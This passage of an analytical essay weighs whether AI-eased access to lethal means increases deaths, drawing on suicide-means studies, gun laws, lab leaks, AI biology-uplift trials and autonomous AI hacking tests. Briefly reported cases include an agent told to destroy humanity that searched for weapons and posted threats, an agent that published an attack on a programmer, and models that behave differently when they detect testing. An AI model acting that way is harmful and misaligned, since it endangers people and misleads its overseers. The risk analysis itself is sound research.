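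Lim and colleagues compared 29 restrictions to see whether people switched to other methods. They plotted the change in deaths by the restricted method against the change in deaths by all other methods and got a slope of −0.06. Complete substitution should give a slope of −1, so they took this as evidence that the changes in other methods were coincidental. I find this less convincing than it sounds, because they used the change in other methods as the predictor, and deaths by other methods rise and fall a good deal for unrelated reasons. That noise would pull the slope toward zero even if everyone had switched. The typical changes are better evidence, since deaths by the restricted method fell by a median of 1.18 per 100,000 people while deaths by other methods hardly changed.

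Sri Lanka phased out three pesticides between 2008 and 2011. By 2015 the rate of pesticide suicides had halved, and an increase in suicides by other methods offset about 5% of that decline. There were about 937 fewer pesticide suicides in 2015 than expected from the trend before the bans.

Few of these studies count attempts as well as deaths, but *An Urgent Need to Restrict Access to Pesticides Based on Human Lethality* covers both in Western Samoa. Suicides there rose after a very toxic pesticide reached the islands and fell after a ban, but attempts did not follow the same pattern. Access to the pesticide seems to have made attempts deadlier without making them more common.

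In 2006 the Israeli army began requiring soldiers to leave their guns on base when they went home for the weekend. Most of the fall in suicides was in weekend shootings, and the weekday rate hardly changed, which suggests that the rule was the cause. But the table's figures, a 70% fall in gun suicides and a 40% fall overall, are hard to reconcile. If nobody switched methods, they fit together only if guns had accounted for 57% of suicides. If the share was higher, either suicides by other methods increased or the 70% describes something narrower, such as weekend suicides. *A military suicide prevention program in the Israeli Defense Force* (Shelef, Laur and colleagues, 2015) reports that the army was also educating soldiers about suicide and supervising them more closely, so the rule may not explain the whole fall.

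Barriers at bridges and cliffs nearly eliminate suicides at the sites that have them. More people then jump elsewhere, and the figures in the table imply that this cancels about two-fifths of the benefit. Other studies find less displacement. After a barrier went up on the West Gate Bridge in Melbourne, jumping suicides fell across the state of Victoria, and *Structural intervention at one bridge decreases the overall jumping suicide rate* found little sign that people traveled farther to other places. A pooled analysis that Steeg and colleagues cite found no statistically significant increase at other sites, but its margin of error ran from a 16% decrease to an increase of more than 150%.

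AI would make a lethal method easier to use, but nearly all of these studies are about methods that became harder to use. *Effectiveness of physical barriers to prevent suicide by jumping from high-risk bridges* describes an exception in Auckland, New Zealand, where suicides at a bridge increased fivefold after the city removed a barrier.

Studies of gun laws and suicide give weaker and less consistent results. Langmann (2025), in *A critical Response to "How firearm legislation impacts firearm mortality"*, cites a review of eleven studies from Canada. Nine found fewer gun suicides after Canada tightened its laws, but seven found that people had switched methods, and the reviewers concluded that the overall suicide rate had not changed. Steeg and colleagues report only small effects for gun restrictions, and they rated 12 of the 20 reviews they covered, on all suicide methods, as critically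 low in quality.

Substitution therefore ranges from slight to nearly complete. Restricting a method saves the most lives when it is common and very lethal and the usual alternatives are less lethal. Under those conditions, easy access can cause many additional deaths even if the number of people who want to die stays the same.

### Australia's gun law

People who want to kill others may be harder to deter. The most famous test came after April 28, 1996, when a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Australia responded by banning civilian ownership of semi-automatic rifles and pump-action shotguns, registering all guns and refusing to accept self-defense as a reason to own one. The authorities destroyed more than a million guns, perhaps a third of those in private hands.

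Simon Chapman and colleagues counted 13 shootings in Australia in which at least five victims died in the 18 years up to and including Port Arthur, and none in the following 22. They put the odds of this happening by chance at one in 200,000, according to Medical Xpress' *Gun laws stopped mass shootings in Australia* (2018). Samara McPhedran, another Australian researcher, had argued that mass shootings are rare and that the country may have returned to normal, since it had few of them before 1987 either.

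The odds depend on whether shootings are independent. If 13 independent shootings fall at random over 40 years, the chance that all of them land in the first 18 is about one in 32,000. If killers copy one another and the shootings come in five bursts, the chance that all five bursts land in those 18 years is about one in 54, which is unlikely but not absurd. Even if chance is ruled out, something other than the law could explain the pattern.

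The critics also object to how Chapman and colleagues chose their cases. Langmann points out that most researchers set the threshold for a mass shooting at three or four deaths. He describes six of the 13 cases as sprees that any type of gun would have allowed, and says that five of the other seven involved guns that the law did not ban. The American criminologist Gary Kleck made a similar argument. Chapman and colleagues answered it in *Australia's 1996 gun law reforms halted mass shootings for 22 years* (2018), accusing him of redefining mass shootings to get rid of the result. The point about gun types is not decisive, because the law also changed who could get a license and how people had to store their guns, which might have stopped a killer who would have used a legal type.

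The run of years without such a shooting ended in May 2018, when a man in Western Australia shot six members of his family. In December 2025 two gunmen killed 15 people at a Hanukkah celebration on Bondi Beach in Sydney. Their guns were legally obtained, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Gun buyback to begin after Bondi Beach massacre conducted with legal guns*. Counting both attacks, the rate of such shootings since Port Arthur is about a tenth of the rate before it. Over the same period the number of guns has risen to a record, according to SBS News' *Thirty years after Port Arthur* (2026). Australia no longer has fewer guns, so if the law did prevent mass shootings, it must have done so by limiting which types of guns people could get or who could get them.

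The evidence on whether Australia's gun law reduced ordinary killings is mixed. *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy* describes a study that compared Australia with a weighted combination of other countries and found that the homicide rate fell after the law but suicide did not. Langmann counts eight studies of the law's effect on gun homicide, seven of which found no effect.

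### Magazine limits in the United States

A limit on how much ammunition a gun's magazine can hold forces a shooter to reload more often, but does not prevent anyone from getting a gun. If such limits work, they should mainly make attacks less deadly, while a permit requirement should mainly reduce the number of attacks.

The Rockefeller Institute of Government (2021) found that American states that required gun permits had fewer mass public shootings, and that states that banned large magazines had fewer victims. RAND, which has spent a decade reviewing studies of American gun laws, was more cautious. Its *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023) found "limited evidence" that magazine bans may reduce mass shootings and the deaths in them. That rating is well below RAND's highest, but Rosanna Smart of RAND told the magazine Governing that no other policy had as much evidence of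 reducing mass public shootings.

The United States also had a national ban on certain semi-automatic rifles and large magazines from 1994 to 2004. According to *Public Mass Shootings*, the number of public mass shootings rose more slowly while the ban was in force. *Impact of Firearm Surveillance on Gun Control Policy* notes that this doesn't show whether the rifles or the magazines mattered. It also cites a finding that 67% of shootings with six or more victims involved large magazines. That figure doesn't show that the magazines caused the extra deaths, because people who want to kill many others may choose larger magazines and might have killed more people even without them.

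Other findings weaken the case for magazine limits. Langmann (2023), in *Mass homicide by firearm in Canada*, describes an American study that found a clear benefit only for killings within families, although one would expect reloading to matter more in a crowd. His own study compared Canadian mass killings (three or more deaths) with and without guns from 1974 to 2020. Canada limited magazines and banned many military-style rifles in the early 1990s, and he found no resulting fall in gun attacks or deaths relative to those involving other methods.

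But his estimate is very imprecise. It is compatible with gun attacks immediately falling by 94% relative to other attacks, and also with their more than doubling. RAND's *The Gun Laws That Work, and the Gun Laws That Don't* (2022) warns that studies that find no statistically significant effect were usually too weak to show what the effect might be. Almost every study of events as rare as mass shootings has this weakness.

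RAND (2026) published the fifth and last scheduled edition of its gun policy review in January, covering 207 studies. RAND is now more confident that requiring a permit to buy a gun may reduce homicides. *Virginia Legislature Moves Semi-Auto and Magazine Ban* (2026), from NRA-ILA, the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, stresses that RAND called the effect of rifle and magazine bans on violent crime "inconclusive". Mass shootings are a tiny part of violent crime, so a ban could prevent some of them without visibly changing the total. The military news site We Are The Mighty reports that the new edition links reductions in suicides and some homicides to laws that limit access in moments of crisis, such as waiting periods. This fits the idea that delay saves lives when people act on impulse.

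### Attackers who switched to cars

In September 2014 a spokesman for the Islamic State told followers who couldn't get a bomb or a gun to use something else, such as a knife or a car. The truck attack in Nice and the wave of imitations that followed seem to show that terrorists who lack one weapon will use another.

Vehicle attacks may also show that a method can spread without becoming easier to use. Cars had been widely available for most of a century, but terrorists seldom drove them into crowds until a famous group recommended the method and other people demonstrated it. The man who drove a truck into a crowd in New Orleans on January 1, 2025, killing 14 people, also had guns and homemade bombs, so the method was not only a fallback for people without guns. Some drivers would presumably have used another weapon otherwise, and others would have done nothing, but nobody knows how many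 there were of each.

A determined killer has many ways to kill several people without a gun. In Langmann's Canadian study, 144 mass killings involved guns and 163 involved other methods, including knives, fire and vehicles. The average death toll was similar, at 3.5 with guns and 3.8 without. For larger attacks, substitutes are harder to find. The vehicle attack in Nice killed 86 people, which was exceptional for that method, while the gunmen and suicide bombers who attacked Paris in November 2015 killed 130.

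### Do these results apply to AI?

No weapon that people can easily get is a substitute for a contagious disease, so the most dangerous effect of AI could be to change the methods of existing attackers, even if it added no new ones. Suppose that 100 people attack crowds each year and kill an average of two people each. If AI doubled the number of attackers, another 200 people would die. If AI instead led one of the original 100 to release a pathogen, with a one-in-a-hundred chance of killing a million people, the expected toll would rise from 200 to about 10,200.

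Restricting access to lethal means can be worthwhile even if it prevents no attacks. Someone who can't get a pathogen and drives into a crowd instead still commits mass murder, but kills far fewer people than a pandemic might. The objection that killers will find another way is much stronger against limits on guns than against limits on help with biological weapons.

There is less evidence that access creates new attackers. In Samoa, the number of suicide attempts did not rise and fall with the supply of pesticide. But after Britain limited the number of painkiller tablets per pack in 1998, hospital admissions for overdoses of the drug fell by 11% to 31% in five of six studies that Steeg and colleagues cite, which suggests fewer or less serious attempts. AI might well lead more people to try, but these studies give no reason to assume that the number would double, as Righetti does, rather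 than rise by 10% or fivefold.

Timing is the biggest difference between suicide and a weapons project. *Controlling Access to Suicide Means* explains that suicidal crises are usually short and that many people have a preferred method, so a delay can keep someone alive until the crisis passes. Anyone who stays committed for the months it would take to build a biological weapon is not acting on impulse, and a chatbot's refusal may only send him to another source. Breivik, for example, did not give up when his bombs proved hard to build.

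A long project gives people many chances to quit. Suppose a weapon takes a year to build, and half of those still working on it lose interest every two months. One in 64 would last long enough to finish. If AI cut the work to six months, one in eight would, which is eight times as many. In that case, anything that slows the work would be very valuable.

The benefit shrinks if a few people never lose interest. If one in 20 never does and the rest behave as before, about 6% would last a year and 17% six months, so AI would less than triple the number who finish. Small obstacles work well against the half-hearted, but adding more of them achieves little once only the most dedicated people remain. Stopping those people takes something they can't overcome with patience, such as a supplier who refuses to sell or a friend who calls the police.

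Killers may also be as attached to particular methods as suicidal people often are, which would make them less likely to switch to a new one. But if mass murder follows fads, as Amodei thinks, a new method could still catch on suddenly, as vehicle attacks did.

A restriction's effect also depends on how much it covers. Lim and colleagues think that replacing household gas worked well because it reached every home fairly quickly, whereas cleaner exhausts came only with new cars. They also find that banning a pesticide has reduced suicides more reliably than licensing its buyers. Britain began to require a license for one concentrated weedkiller in 1972, but suicides with it rose from between five and ten a year to 30 by 1977. Safeguards on the leading AI models are more like the license than the replacement of household gas, because anyone can download an open-weight model that is some months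 behind. A delay of a few months can outlast a suicidal crisis, but someone prepared to spend a year on a weapon could wait for an open-weight model to catch up.

If AI does change how often people attempt such attacks, the change will take a long time to detect. Australia had 13 mass shootings before its gun law, and researchers still disagree about the law's effect. Groups that might have wanted to cause an epidemic are even rarer than mass shootings.

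## Careless and curious amateurs

Poisonous household gas killed people by accident as well as by suicide, and safer gas prevented both kinds of death. Likewise, counting the people who want to kill everyone leaves out those who might do it by accident. John Sotos's model in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* includes both, using a yearly rate that covers every reason someone might set off a civilization-ending technology, "intended or not", including folly and ineptitude. But he assumed the values of that rate, so his model can't show how much of the danger comes from people who mean no harm.

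Critch and Tsimerman also describe a future in which machines gradually take over the economy and stop growing food for people, so everyone dies although nobody intended to kill. Amateurs play no part in this story. A more familiar worry is that someone will build, test or release something dangerous without expecting any harm.

### Motives other than malice

Bostrom's list of people who might destroy a city includes some who want to "see what would happen". Curious people might settle for a safe demonstration. Thrill-seekers enjoy the danger, so a warning may make the project more appealing to them. Overconfident people want to be safe and wrongly believe that they are. Others publish a dangerous discovery to become known for it, and leave strangers to decide what to do with it. Still others act to serve the public good when most people in their position would have decided against acting.

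In 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier announced that his laboratory had made a deadly bird flu contagious among mammals, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka reached a similar result separately. An American advisory board recommended against publishing their papers, according to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, but both came out in 2012. Scientists gain status by publishing first, but they may also sincerely believe that publication helps the world prepare, and the two motives are hard to tell apart.

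### A potting shed and a warehouse

David Hahn was 17 when he tried to build a nuclear reactor in his mother's potting shed near Detroit. He told Silverstein (*The Radioactive Boy Scout*, 1998) that his experiments helped him escape his emotions and "gave me some respect". He also liked breaking rules and causing explosions, so he was probably after thrills as well as knowledge. He never achieved a sustained chain reaction and knew he couldn't. But when his Geiger counter picked up radiation five houses away, he got scared and began to dismantle the device.

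On August 31, 1994, police looking into a possible tire theft searched Hahn's car and found radioactive material. The following summer the Environmental Protection Agency spent about $60,000 removing the shed. By then his mother had thrown out most of the worst material. Officials found no noticeable damage to plants or animals, but thought that radioactive dust could have endangered 40,000 residents. Dave Minnaar, a state radiation expert, told Silverstein that regulators had presumed an average person could not get the technology or materials. In 2007 police caught Hahn hoarding stolen smoke detectors, according to WFIU (2019), so the first scare had apparently not deterred him.

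The unlicensed laboratory in Reedley, California, was a business with largely untrained staff. In December 2022 a city inspector noticed a garden hose sticking out of a supposedly vacant warehouse. Inside she found thousands of vials and about 1,000 mice, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Investigation Into the Reedley Biolab*. Some labels named pathogens, including HIV. People searching for weapons can easily overlook a hazard that nobody meant to create. Local officials told the committee that the FBI closed its initial inquiry after about two months because it believed the building held no weapons of mass destruction.

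The owner, Jia Bei Zhu, had sold more than a million faulty COVID tests. His employees included former cellphone salespeople and supermarket workers, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Guilty Verdict for California Biolab Operator* (2026). Federal agencies concluded that the pathogens were left over from a failed effort to make tests and posed no risk to humans. The House committee had earlier called the risks unknowable because so many vials went untested, and it saw no clear reason for a business that resold fake tests to have pathogens. Prosecutors had more evidence by the time of the trial, but they still could not know what the untested vials contained.

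A jury convicted Zhu of fraud and of lying to regulators. His lawyers then asked for a new trial, and the court moved his sentencing to December 14 (KMJ, *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley*, 2026). State officials did not go in to remove the last materials until November 2026 (KMJ, *Remaining Materials Inside Illegal Reedley Bio Lab To Be Destroyed Today*, 2026). Zhu seems to have been indifferent to safety rather than curious about biology.

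The police who found Hahn and the inspector who found Zhu's laboratory were both looking into something else. Other people have probably run similar projects unnoticed.

### Accidents by trained people

Robert Tappan Morris was a graduate student in computer science at Cornell when he released a worm, a program that copies itself, onto the internet on November 2, 1988. He was a skilled programmer working on a private project, so he was not quite an amateur or a professional. He was a known prankster and designed the worm to spread slowly and secretly, according to the FBI's *The Morris Worm* (2018). A bug made it spread much faster than he expected, according to MIT's *The Robert Morris Internet Worm*. Within 24 hours it had infected about 6,000 of the 60,000 computers then online, according to Purdue cyberTAP's *Do you know what the Morris worm is?* (2024). A similar mistake in a program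 that didn't copy itself would have crashed only Morris's own machine.

Professionals probably caused the most serious accident of this kind, the influenza pandemic of 1977. The H1N1 flu virus had disappeared from humans in 1957. Twenty years later it turned up in northeastern China and spread around the world. *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century* reports that the illness was generally mild and almost entirely confined to people under 25, because younger people had never been exposed to the virus. Its genes were nearly identical to those of strains from 1950. A flu virus that had been circulating since then would have changed a great deal, so most researchers suspect that this one had been stored in a freezer.

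*The Growing Phenomenon of 'Frozen' Virus Genome Sequences* concludes that the pandemic most likely began with a laboratory accident or an escape from a live-vaccine trial. If so, it may have been the work of people trying to prevent a pandemic. They would have had a warning. *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* recounts that experts at a World Health Organization meeting in April 1976 had urged extreme caution with live vaccines made from another H1N1 strain.

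*Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* points out that nobody has confirmed the leak. *The Modes of Evolutionary Emergence of Primal and Late Pandemic Influenza Virus* accepts it as one possible explanation, but notes that one of the virus's genes resembles that of a 1947 strain. It also argues that the laboratory responsible would have admitted the leak by now. That argument is weak, because Moscow took 13 years to admit the 1979 anthrax leak from a Soviet military plant, which killed at least 66 people.

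The anthrax case comes from *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026), which lists 70 reported leaks between 1901 and 2024. Of these, 56 infected people in the wider community and 29 killed someone. The true proportions are probably lower, because a leak that harms nobody is less likely to be reported. One virus on the list, which probably escaped from a laboratory in 1995, infected at least 100,000 people in Venezuela and Colombia and killed about 300. By comparison, the Rajneeshees' deliberate poisoning of salad bars made at least 751 people ill.

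Dhawan and colleagues closely studied seven outbreaks, all of which began with professionals. But professionals handle dangerous pathogens every day, and very few amateurs have ever worked with one, so this doesn't mean that amateurs would be safer with the same pathogens.

### The unilateralist's curse

Harm can also come from careful, well-meaning people if enough of them decide separately. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which any member can act alone and everyone wants what is best for the world. Suppose ten scientists could each publish a discovery that would do more harm than good, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that publication would help. If they decide independently, there is a 40% chance that at least one publishes.

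That figure comes from the formula for the chance of at least one attack, with mistakes in place of murderous wishes. If each of n people has probability q of misjudging a harmful act as good, the chance that someone acts is 1 − (1 − q)^n. Here q can be far higher than any plausible rate of mass murder, because decent people often misjudge things.

| People able to act (n) | Each errs 0.5% of the time | Each errs 1% of the time | Each errs 5% of the time |
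|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 10% | 40% |
| 100 | 39% | 63% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many people before him could have done the same. Austin reportedly thought that a few rabbits "could do little harm", but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

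Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position hold back enough to cancel the bias toward action. They could vote, for example. If ten people each have an independent 5% chance of error, the chance that six or more of them wrongly vote for a harmful act is about three in a million. People who can't consult one another could demand stronger evidence than usual before acting, just as a sensible bidder at an auction bids less because the winner is often whoever overestimated the prize. In 1974 American microbiologists paused research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety, and agreed on guidelines the next year.

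The principle's inventors admit that the historical record is awkward for it. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against leaking them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds on this concession to argue that acting alone has usually been beneficial. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects that agents aren't inherently prone to the curse, because people who know they are fallible will already be more cautious. Both objections have some force for leaks and inventions, whose harm people can often limit afterward. But one mistake with a self-spreading weapon could outweigh the benefits of many good decisions.

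### How AI could help or harm

AI could enlarge the group of people able to act. If ten people can do something and each has a 5% chance of misjudging it, the chance that at least one of them misjudges it is about 40%. If AI makes a hundred people capable of it, each person's chance has to fall to about 0.5% to keep the overall risk near 40%.

AI could also lower that chance. Better advice makes a murderer more dangerous, but it can make careless people safer because they would rather not hurt anyone. When a friend warned Hahn that real reactors need a means of control, he tried to add one, and he began to take the reactor apart when it proved inadequate. An AI reviewing Morris's code might have found the bug that made the worm spread so fast.

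How well this works depends on the motive. An overconfident person needs an adviser who will disagree, and some models have agreed with users too readily. If a model refuses to help a curious person, they may carry on without any safety advice. An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission answered Hahn's letters thinking he was a professor, and couldn't see that he was working in a potting shed. A chatbot often has just as little information about where its user is working, though it may have months of conversation to draw on.

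If many people rely on the same model, their mistakes also stop being independent. Suppose all ten scientists follow one model's recommendation, and the model is wrong 5% of the time. The chance that somebody publishes then falls from 40% to 5%, though all ten publish when the model is wrong. This is a large improvement, because one publication is enough to do the harm. The improvement would disappear if people tried different models until one approved.

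Hobbyists can also set an AI loose. In 2023 an anonymous user told an AI agent called ChaosGPT to destroy humanity, apparently to see what it would do. It searched the web for powerful weapons and posted threats on Twitter, but harmed nobody. In February 2026 another hobbyist's agent published a post attacking a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code. The owner later called the project a social experiment and denied having told the agent to write the post. The harm was small, but the owner evidently hadn't foreseen it, and agents have become far more capable since 2023.

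Some invented figures show when accidents would matter more than attacks. Suppose AI makes a billion people capable of dangerous biology. At Righetti's best guess of one in a billion per year, one of them would try to start an epidemic each year. If one in 100,000 took up a risky project out of curiosity each year, and one project in a thousand let something escape, there would be ten accidental releases a year. But most hobbyists, unlike an attacker, would have no reason to seek out a germ that spreads. If only one accidental release in a hundred involved a germ capable of causing an epidemic, such accidents would happen once a decade, and attacks would be the larger concern.

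### Unfinished projects and home biology

Amateurs seldom finish hard projects. Hahn spent years on his reactor and never came close to making it work, and Zhu's company failed even to manufacture COVID tests. The accidents that spread furthest came from trained people. AI may narrow this gap by helping beginners through setbacks, but a hobbyist with no grudge or cause may lose interest sooner than a terrorist.

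Home biologists, who experiment in garages and shared community laboratories, have so far caused little of the harm that people once feared. Nobody has publicly documented an outbreak that began with a hobbyist. In 2011 groups in Europe and North America drew up codes of ethics that stress safety and peaceful purposes. These codes are part of the reason for the good record, but most hobbyists have also worked with harmless organisms and lacked the skill to make dangerous ones. The codes have not yet been tested among hobbyists who have that skill.

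Norms like these work best when other people can see what someone is doing. Hahn never let anyone watch his experiments. Shared laboratories give beginners a reason to work around others, because experienced members can show them what to do and notice when a project looks unsafe. A beginner who gets the same instruction from a chatbot can work at home, where nobody will notice an unsafe project.

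## Trials of AI assistance and records of its misuse

Trials with volunteers can show how much a chatbot teaches a beginner about laboratory work. Records of real attacks cover people who intend harm, but nobody can rerun an attack without the AI to see what difference it made.

### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of this kind. In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks, they could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The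 models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

The volunteers attempted five tasks that resemble steps in building a virus from a known genetic sequence. They began by learning to measure small volumes of liquid. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus that researchers often use. The last task was measuring RNA. The staff set goals but gave no instructions, and the volunteers had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The judges did not know who had used AI.

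| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks, as the researchers assumed beforehand | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| All three core tasks, as outside forecasters predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| All three core tasks, actual result | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Cell task, all volunteers | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Cell task, volunteers who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

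Almost all participants failed, with or without AI, and nine successes are too few to reveal anything but a very large difference between the groups. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of finishing the core tasks, a trial like theirs would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it.

The researchers found more signs of a benefit in partial progress. The volunteers with AI succeeded at the cell task about six days sooner, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 tracked steps. From the results of all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. The plausible range is from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowers the chance of success, to 2.62.

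Anthropic's estimate was higher. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that, by the company's mid-2025 measurements, models were perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. The Active Site trial is compatible with doubling but makes tripling look unlikely, at least for beginners doing these tasks with mid-2025 models.

An effect of 1.4 on each task could add up over a longer project. If a project required five such tasks, and success at one did not affect success at another, the chance of completing all five would rise nearly sixfold. In practice, people who do well at one task tend to do well at others, which reduces the total gain. For the three core tasks together, the estimated effect was only 1.3, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35.

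Lack of skill is one of the barriers that stop people who wish to attack. If the trial measured that barrier, it stops about 93% of beginners who have only the internet, and even perfect advice could multiply the number who get past it by no more than about 15. In a real attack, a much smaller share would probably get past it, because Active Site gave its volunteers a laboratory, materials and a harmless virus, and let them do the tasks separately instead of carrying one project from start to finish. But the volunteers had at most 156 hours and could not study the subject at home, whereas a determined attacker could keep going for a year.

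### Better scores on a computer

AI helps beginners far more on computer-based tests. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 people with little biological experience difficult questions and design problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Those who could use AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet (plausible range 2.6 to 6.9). Beginners with AI scored higher than experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken.

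Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy answered the written questions, so the results depend heavily on a few individuals. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Even so, these limits are unlikely to fully explain a fourfold difference. Most participants (89.6%) also reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

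One of these tests was the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio introduced in 2025 to measure the practical knowledge that virologists use when an experiment goes wrong. OpenAI's model o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists, even within their own specialties. A question can list up to ten statements, and the test-taker has to pick out all the true ones. This reasonably tests whether a model can find the fault in an experiment that a virologist has described, but someone first has to run the experiment and describe it.

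### Why the two kinds of test disagree

Virologists write test questions precisely and include the relevant details, whereas beginners have to work out for themselves what to ask. If the answer is wrong or incomplete, beginners may not notice or know what to ask next. Hong and colleagues suggest that this is why other studies have found AI so useful to trained researchers. Transformer reports that when Google and Anthropic had experts test their models on biological threats, the models generally sped up experts' research but gave novices too little detail and poor strategic advice. This supports the view that AI increases the danger from skilled people more than the danger from untrained ones.

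Beginners also failed to get the most out of the models. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the models often scored higher alone than beginners did using them. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the volunteers with AI never showed it a picture of their work. However, volunteers who used AI more did no better at the cell task, so encouraging more use would not necessarily have helped.

Some of the work is also easier to learn by watching someone do it. Both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, volunteers with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

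The models also made mistakes. They gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often recommended the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Volunteers with AI ordered supplies sooner than those without it but were about as likely to order the right ones.

AI could help beginners at every step of a long project for some time before many of them finished it, after which the number who did might rise quickly. Suppose a project has ten steps and a beginner has a 75% chance of getting past each one. About 6% of beginners will finish, close to the share in the trial. If better advice raises the chance at each step to 80%, 11% will finish, and if it raises it to 90%, 35% will.

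### Newer models

The models in both studies are now more than a year old. OpenAI released GPT-5 only two weeks before the laboratory trial ended. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst newer models could do. Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of similar size with models from late 2026.

Developers have meanwhile raised their own risk ratings. In December 2025 OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of being able to help novices cause severe biological harm, according to Transformer. In September 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5.1 its CB-1 rating, which concerns help with known weapons. These judgments are based largely on tests of the models, and they have the same problem as the virology test. In the document that accompanied Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was "not sure how uplift measured on an evaluation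 translates into real world uplift". Models also increasingly detect when they are being tested, so they may behave differently in a test than with a real user.

Better models should remove some, but not all, of the obstacles the volunteers met. Wrong DNA sequences are the model's error, and Hong and colleagues note that newer systems built for biology make significantly fewer such errors. A model that asks good questions could make up for a beginner who doesn't know what to ask. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organization, told Transformer that he expects AI agents to run specialized biological software for their users and explain the results in plain language. Poor manual technique is harder to correct through conversation. Some laboratories now let customers send instructions to robots, which may eventually help untrained people more than a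 better chatbot would, although in early 2026 much of the work was still too complicated to automate fully.

### Hacking without a person

Hacking takes place on computers, so a model can carry out a whole attack without relying on a beginner. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks and measures how far models get in attacking them. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over a small, weakly defended network from start to finish, succeeding in three of its ten attempts at AISI's test.

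By December two OpenAI models had beaten a much harder network, Zero Energy, in every completed run. The network had stronger security, and its designers had not deliberately left a way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs.

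The median run cost $168, far less than a company would pay a professional security tester for a day. The quickest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). At the median cost, someone could attack a thousand networks for $168,000.

Real attacks would be harder. AISI switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup mistake gave the model extra access at the start. The public version would also refuse some requests. Still, the result shows how quickly an expert skill can become easy to obtain once a model no longer needs a capable person to direct it. It can't show how soon the same might happen in biology, where a person or machine has to handle the materials.

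### The PHP flaws of October 2026

On October 21, 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by most of the world's websites, released emergency patches for two critical flaws, together called PHP2Shell. Researchers had found the flaws with the help of AI. Because so many people suddenly had the same opportunity to break into websites, the episode is a rough test of how quickly a dangerous new ability leads to harm.

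Attackers began even before the patches came out. The first attempts date from October 17, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*. By October 22 the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of them. Officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan said that none had yet succeeded, as Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, reports. (The BSI is Germany's cybersecurity agency.)

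Four days later there were still no public reports of a confirmed break-in at a real organization, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. One laboratory's monitoring systems had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 internet addresses in 70 countries. A researcher had also seen 35 successful attacks on decoy servers he had set up to be easy targets.

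But some attackers had already succeeded by then. On October 29, Greig (2026) reported in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* that one security firm had seen at least six successful attacks. Another firm, Dream, had found 24 compromised firewalls, most of them hit on October 23 and 24. Dream attributed the campaign to a Chinese group that had picked 240 targets from about 19,000 firewalls and adapted its tools to them. The group had installed Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and used the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi. Dream's evidence does not establish how much these systems contributed.

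Later coverage is mixed. The headline of *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) described a new form of the attack that "ravages servers", possibly the same campaign. On December 3, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the episode had been a real emergency or "mass hysteria", which suggests that attackers had not gone on to break into millions of websites.

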